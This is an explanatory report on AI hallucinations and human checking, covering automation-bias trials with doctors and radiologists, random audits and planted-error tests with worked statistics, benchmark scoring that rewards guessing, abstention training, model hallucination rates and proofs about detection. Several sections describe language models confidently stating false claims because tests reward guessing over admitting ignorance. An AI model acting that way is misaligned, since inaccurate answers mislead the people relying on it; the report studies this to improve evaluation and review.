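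Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

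Doctors who received faulty recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the faulty recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training course may still have helped.

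Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

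| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Reading an image is unlike checking a sentence, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often reviewers would miss errors in text. Still, the results show that experts can overlook evidence in front of them when a machine contradicts it.

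In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They studied it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say 10.

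In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer incorrectly. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 percent of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, although about half its answers were wrong.

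These participants were solving puzzles with optional help, and nobody had asked them to review anything. A professional reviewer should be more suspicious. But the participants could have checked every answer with a little arithmetic, whereas a reviewer of a legal brief has to find and read the decisions it cites.

Ordinary reviewing is probably harder than these experiments in one respect, because errors are rarer. Biro's team put errors in 22 percent of the drafts, and the diagnosis trial put them in half the cases one group saw. The earlier estimate for ordinary text was errors in 1.3 percent of claims. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as when they search X-rays of luggage for weapons. Biro's team suspected that something similar happened even in their test, where the doctors may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine.

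Real hallucinations can also be harder to spot than people expect. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and 58 percent of those said poor content was the main sign. A reader who relies on that sign will miss an invented quotation in a well-written paragraph. However, the patients in the diagnosis trial were fictitious, and doctors may look harder when a real patient could be harmed.

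### What helped reviewers

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants a reason to check. Each correct answer earned them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and they learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
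| Correct when it was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants who got both money and immediate feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers, but they still did much worse with a misleading chatbot than with none. Because they got both, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. An employer could easily offer the money, but immediate feedback requires someone who already knows the right answer.

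Extra time alone did little to stop people from following the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3 percent of its wrong answers when they had 30 seconds per question, and 74.6 percent when they had no time limit. Without the chatbot, removing the time limit raised the share of correct answers from 32.6 to 46.9 percent. Extra time helps people who are thinking a problem through, but it doesn't make them check an answer that already looks right.

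A warning on particular answers can do that. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained doctors and six cases, three of which came with faulty recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

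The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. That is a useful gain, though the interval includes very small ones. The method also depends on the three rating models detecting the error. Language models often make the same mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer could make a doctor more confident in it.

A program can also help by reducing how much people have to read. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested this on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. Experts had found hallucinations in 20 of them. A specially trained model selected 272 reviews for a closer look, including all 20. A person would have 77 percent fewer reviews to read, and the share with a hallucination would rise from 1.7 to 7.4 percent.

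Claude Opus 4.7 found only 17 of the 20 but raised only about three false alarms, so a person would have about 20 reviews to read. The specially trained model is the better choice only if finding the last three is worth reading another 250 reviews. Neither result accounts for hallucinations that the experts missed.

Human checking seems to work best when the question is narrow and the evidence is close at hand. The people who confirmed flagged references for GPTZero, ICLR and ACL had to decide only whether a particular work existed as cited, and the reporter who exposed Rosenbaum's book asked about one quotation. People can also catch errors that software misses. In İlter's new audit, nine of the 13 fabricated references mixed real and false details. An automated comparison of author names flagged two of them, and someone had to read the entries to find the rest. None of these examples compares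 reviewers who had the source beside the claim with reviewers who didn't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Reviewers could also write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers indirect support. Among participants without rewards, those who used the chatbot at most once got 47.6 percent right when it was set to give correct answers and 41.9 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who used it more often got 77.2 and 26.8 percent. But participants chose how often to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

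Reviewers who answer first also lose much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. This would suit a radiologist, who has to look at the mammogram anyway, but it would be impractical for an editor, who would have to write a 300-page book to check one.

### Random audits

A small team can check a random sample of the 15 billion claims made each day to estimate how many are wrong, though people can't read them all.

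Suppose a share *p* of all claims are hallucinations, and an auditor draws *n* claims at random. Each claim has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that the whole sample is sound is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 300, the chance of finding no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. An auditor who checks 300 claims and finds nothing wrong can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 percent. The 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5 percent of the time.

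To find the limit for a sample of any size, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. The table shows what a clean sample would establish and how long checking it would take at five minutes a claim.

| Claims checked, with no errors found | Error rate is below | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
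| 300 | 1% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 83 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of claims, so a random sample of 300 establishes the same limit for 100,000 claims as for 15 billion. Random audit is therefore the one use of human reviewers that need not take more work as the amount of text grows.

Most samples will contain some hallucinations. If 1.3 percent of claims are hallucinated, a sample of 300 would contain about four on average, which is too few for a precise estimate. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 39, and the auditor could place the true rate between roughly 0.9 and 1.7 percent.

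An audit removes almost none of the errors it measures. Even if a sample of 300 claims contains no errors, as many as 150 million of the 15 billion daily claims could be false, and all of them would reach readers. The benefit comes from the company's response, such as withdrawing a faulty feature, changing a checker's threshold or returning to an older model. The company then has to draw a new sample, because the old result doesn't apply to the changed system.

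The formula also assumes that auditors notice every error in the sample. If they notice only a share *s* of the errors, a clean sample puts a limit on *s* × *p* instead of *p*, and the limit on the error rate becomes about 3/(*n* × *s*). Doctors in Biro's experiment caught each planted error at most 35 percent of the time. If auditors caught 35 percent of errors, finding none in 300 claims would show only that the error rate was below 2.8 percent.

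Audits can be more thorough than ordinary review because they check only a small sample of claims. One person could spend an hour on each of 300 claims in less than two months. The auditor could read the sources, consult a specialist and get a second opinion, none of which is possible for every claim a model makes.

A chatbot can have a low overall error rate but a serious problem in one subject. Suppose 2 percent of its claims are about medicine and one in five of those is wrong. These errors would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, and a sample of 300 claims would include only about six medical ones. To measure accuracy in medicine, a company has to draw a separate sample of medical claims. At five minutes a claim, each subject measured with a sample of 300 adds another 25 hours of review.

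Clustered errors can also mislead an auditor. İlter estimates that 0.14 percent of references were fabricated, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 percent. That interval matches what a standard formula gives if every reference is independent. But 11 of the 13 fabricated references were in two of the 50 surveys, and with two other surveys in their place, the audit might have found only two fakes. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty about survey papers in general. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking one claim from each of 300 answers instead of every claim in 30 answers.

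Companies can use the same method to measure what a checker or reviewer misses, by sampling only from accepted claims. Masimov and colleagues did this with 100 accepted claims, but their estimate has a wide range because the sample was small.

### Planted errors as a test of reviewers

A company can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the material they review. Suppose it plants 100 errors among thousands of claims, and the reviewers catch 70 of them along with 14 real hallucinations. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 14 are about 70 percent of the real hallucinations, so there were about 20 in total and the reviewers missed about six. With only 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 78 percent.

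The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the estimate will be wrong. Reviewers who catch every "John Doe" may still miss a real title with the wrong authors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers a model for choosing a realistic range of errors, although it tested AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts. Its 145 planted errors included small numerical changes, such as a speed-up of 2.25 times that became 2.5 times in the abstract. Others overstated the results, as when a method that "performs comparably" to earlier ones became one that "consistently surpasses" them. The hardest to check were contradictions that a reader could find only by looking at a figure. A company that records results for each type of error can learn which ones its reviewers overlook, and write a rule or buy a checker for those.

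Planting errors may also make reviewers better at the job. The company knows the right answers, so it can tell reviewers as soon as they miss an error, giving them the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants had. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. But the company has to keep a list of every planted error and remove any that reviewers miss before the text goes out. If it loses track of a wrong dose in a reply to a patient, the test could harm the patient.

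## Whether better models would make checking unnecessary

If models made fewer errors, checkers and reviewers would have less to catch. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose reducing errors by changing how developers score the tests they use to compare models.

### How tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

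Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human preferences also rewards confident answers, whether or not they are correct. If so, better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

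The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Each question would come with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints it as 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 75 percent sure would gain an average of 0.75 points from right answers and lose 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from wrong ones, so it breaks even. At 60 percent, answering would cost it 0.6 points on average.

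Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30 percent chance of getting each of the other 40 right. One guesses on those 40 and gets, on average, 12 right and 28 wrong, while the other responds "I don't know" to all 40.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the guessing model | Score of the cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most current tests) | 0 | 72 | 60 |
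| 0.5 | 1 | 44 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −12 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −180 | 60 |

Hallucination researchers have penalised wrong answers before, and so have some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, so that a model can decide whether to guess based on how heavily errors are penalised. And they want the penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because if they appear only in specialised hallucination tests, a cautious model will still look worse on everything else.

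### Objections and evidence from training

Having a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold works only if that confidence tracks its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that some wrong answers are common human misconceptions that the model reproduces, rather than random guesses. A model that is 95 percent sure of a misconception will state it even when the threshold is 90 percent.

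The same paper warns that an automatic grader can reject a valid answer because the wording isn't on its list. Heavy penalties for wrong answers make such mistakes much more serious. If a grader wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct answers, even a model that is always right will have only 90 percent of its answers accepted. At a threshold of 0.9, it would gain nothing on average by answering, and training on those scores could produce a model that declines questions it could answer.

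Researchers also disagree about where to apply penalties. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding them to SWE-bench, a test of software repair. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its own test of guessing, it agreed that penalty-free grading encourages models to attempt everything, but argued that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as coding new features. A programmer can run the code and discard a failed attempt, but there is no similar way to test an invented birthday.

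Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is crude for longer text. It counts a biography with one false claim and a biography with ten as equally wrong, and it treats a trivial error like a dangerous one. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

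Early training results support the central idea. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models rewarded for saying "I don't know" as well as for answering correctly. This can have the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" *r*, answering has the higher expected reward only when confidence exceeds *r*, as it would with a threshold of *r* in the scheme above. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But the training relied on answers that a program could verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Restraint is harder to reward in a long report, where a grader would first have to check every claim.

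### How far current models differ

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version has 3,000, after the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

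These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model got right. A model that knows a lot has few questions left to guess at. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79 percent. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. It therefore got about 12 percent of all questions wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of 57 percent, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

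The next table estimates results per 100 questions using the same kind of arithmetic. The last two columns show what each model would score with a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score with a penalty of 3 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 14 | −88 |
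| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 43 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 42 | 30 |

With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.2 is clearly the best of the four models and Argon the worst. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models are tied, within the rounding of the published figures. With a penalty of 9, Argon is well ahead. The models might have answered differently if their instructions had mentioned these penalties, but the choice between them depends on how much harm an error does.

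The drawback of Argon's restraint is that it left half the questions without a full answer. Users have to look those up elsewhere, but they know which ones they are. Opus 5.5 gave 82 answers and didn't indicate which 17 were wrong.

A scoring rule can reward caution too much. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 percent of the weight in the firm's overall index and a low hallucination rate 5 percent. Suppose Fable 5.2 replaced one "I don't know" per 1,000 questions with a right answer. Its accuracy would rise by 0.1 points, but its hallucination rate would also rise, by about 0.27 points, because wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Its index score would fall very slightly. The firm's net score doesn't have this flaw, because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

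The rates also depend on the questions and the settings. In September, Artificial Analysis measured rates of 15 percent for Argon and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test. On the new version, Argon's rate was 4 percent and GPT-6 Astra's was 50 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 percent at high reasoning effort and 4 percent at medium.

A developer's own figure may be very different from these. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 percent later that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the model's performance. A customer could therefore find rates of 2 and 51 percent for the same model within a month, from two different tests.

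Restraint on questions like these doesn't carry over to work with a document. Hobbs and Hinson cite a 12.1 percent hallucination rate for Argon on Vectara's summaries. A model that summarises an article already has the facts it needs, so learning to admit ignorance may not stop it from misreading them or adding to them. A company whose product summarises documents would therefore still need a grounded checker.

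### Proofs that models must hallucinate

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have asked whether any improvement could eliminate hallucination. The most informative proofs concern base models. Developers make a base model by fitting it to a huge collection of text, a step called pretraining. Further training then turns it into a chatbot.

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible false ones chosen at random. A base model can take this quiz without any extra training. If there are |*E*| plausible false statements, the model accepts a statement when its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|*E*|, and rejects it otherwise. They prove that

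error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration, which here means the difference between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the training text.

The proof follows from the two ways to get a quiz question wrong. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes write it. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives it too little probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so unless the model is miscalibrated, most of the missing probability goes to false statements. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. A calibrated model that got 10 percent of a birthday quiz wrong would write the wrong date at least 19.7 percent of the time.

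Some errors in the quiz disappear with a better model. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already quantified such errors, using a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, roughly 20 percent of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays don't appear at all. A base model that imitates the text will supply dates for those people too, and nearly all will be wrong.

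The 2025 paper extends this result to questions and to models that can say "I don't know". With *N* training examples, and a share *s* of them about facts that appear once, the error rate is at least

*s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

with 99 percent probability. If *s* is 20 percent and there are a billion examples about birthdays, the minimum is 18.9 percent, less δ. With a million examples it is only 7.7 percent, because the third term is larger.

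Neither number predicts how often a chatbot will be wrong. The proof assumes that the facts are random and unrelated, that each has only one possible wording, and that the model is calibrated. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, but later training can change that, and δ may then be large enough to reduce the minimum to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that escapes the limit by using a calculator and a list of questions with answers, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

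Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reach the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) because they define the problem differently. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then construct an imaginary world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong about the question that shares its number and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

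In this argument, every question has a single right answer, and "I don't know" counts as wrong. The program with the calculator would therefore fail, even though it never misled anyone. The proof also uses a world constructed so that every model fails. And because the number of questions is infinite, a model could make infinitely many errors and still be wrong only once in a trillion answers. The result rules out a model that answers everything correctly in every conceivable world, so it has very little bearing on a customer-service chatbot.

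Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, about models that go beyond their training text. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Argon's results are similar, with very few wrong answers and many missing ones, although the proofs don't predict how many.

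### Proofs about automatic detection

If models can't avoid every error, a program might still detect the errors they make. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues asked whether a detector that receives more and more examples is guaranteed to eventually judge a model correctly. They found that this depends on whether the examples include errors labelled as errors.

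As a simplified example, suppose a model claims that a museum is open every day, forever. That may be true, or the museum may shut permanently after some day. The detector receives only true statements, such as "The museum was open on day 1", and may receive the same one many times.

If the detector receives only statements about day 1 for long enough, it must eventually flag the model as hallucinating, since the museum may have closed after that day. When a statement about day 2 arrives, the detector has to withdraw the flag. If it then receives only statements about day 2 for a long time, it must flag the model again, and the same can happen with day 3 and every later day. If the museum never closes, the detector keeps raising false alarms and never settles on an answer. If it stops flagging the model, it will be wrong in a world where the museum did close.

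A single labelled error, such as "The museum was open on day 4: false", can rule out a possibility that fits every true example. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true examples alone is impossible for most collections of possible truths. If the detector also sees labelled errors, detection becomes possible for every collection that can be put in a numbered list. The detector can go down the list and keep the first possibility that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong possibility will eventually conflict with a label, so the detector will reach the right one and stay there.

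"Eventually" could be a very long time. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of perfect labels, and it doesn't establish how many a company would need or how often the detector would be wrong before it converges. It also concerns a detector that has to infer the truth from examples, which is much harder than looking up a citation in a complete legal database. The proof still gives a practical reason to pay for labelled errors, on which MiniCheck and conformal filtering already depend.

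### What fewer errors do to a checker

As a model makes fewer errors, each remaining one takes more review time to find, because a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. In the HALLMARK test of scientific references, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 91.6% of the fake references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 references, with five minutes of review for each flag.

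| Share of references that are fake | Flags | Fakes caught | Precision | Review time per fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 176 | 18.3 | 10% | 48 minutes |
| 0.5% | 165 | 4.6 | 3% | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 162 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 15 hours |

Precision could drop more than the table shows, because training a model to abstain removes the errors it was unsure about, which are the ones methods such as SelfCheckGPT catch best. The remaining errors are more likely to be confident misconceptions. If the detection rate also fell to 0.7, precision at the 0.5 percent base rate would be about 2 percent.

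It may still be too early to drop the checker. With a base rate of 2 percent, the original model writes 20 fakes per 1,000 references, and 1.7 of them get past the checker. A model with a 0.5 percent rate and no checker leaves five. If *r* is the detection rate and reviewers recognise a share *s* of the errors put in front of them, a new model without a checker has to make fewer errors than the old one by a factor of

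1/(1 − *rs*)

to leave readers equally well off. With perfect reviewers and a detection rate of 0.916, that factor is about 12. If reviewers recognise only half of the flagged errors, it is 1.8. A company whose reviewers are tired and careless would therefore gain more from a model that made half as many errors than from its present checker, while one with excellent reviewers would need a far greater improvement before it could do without them.

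A company can also keep the checker and make it stricter about what it flags. If the base rate falls from 2 to 0.5 percent, the false-positive rate has to fall from 0.161 to about 0.04 to keep precision at 10 percent. The cascade that Kim and colleagues built for HALLMARK had a false-positive rate of 0.037 on their main test, which would give a precision of about 12 percent at the 0.5 percent base rate. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the cascade's precision would be below 3 percent, and its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 to restore 10 percent precision.
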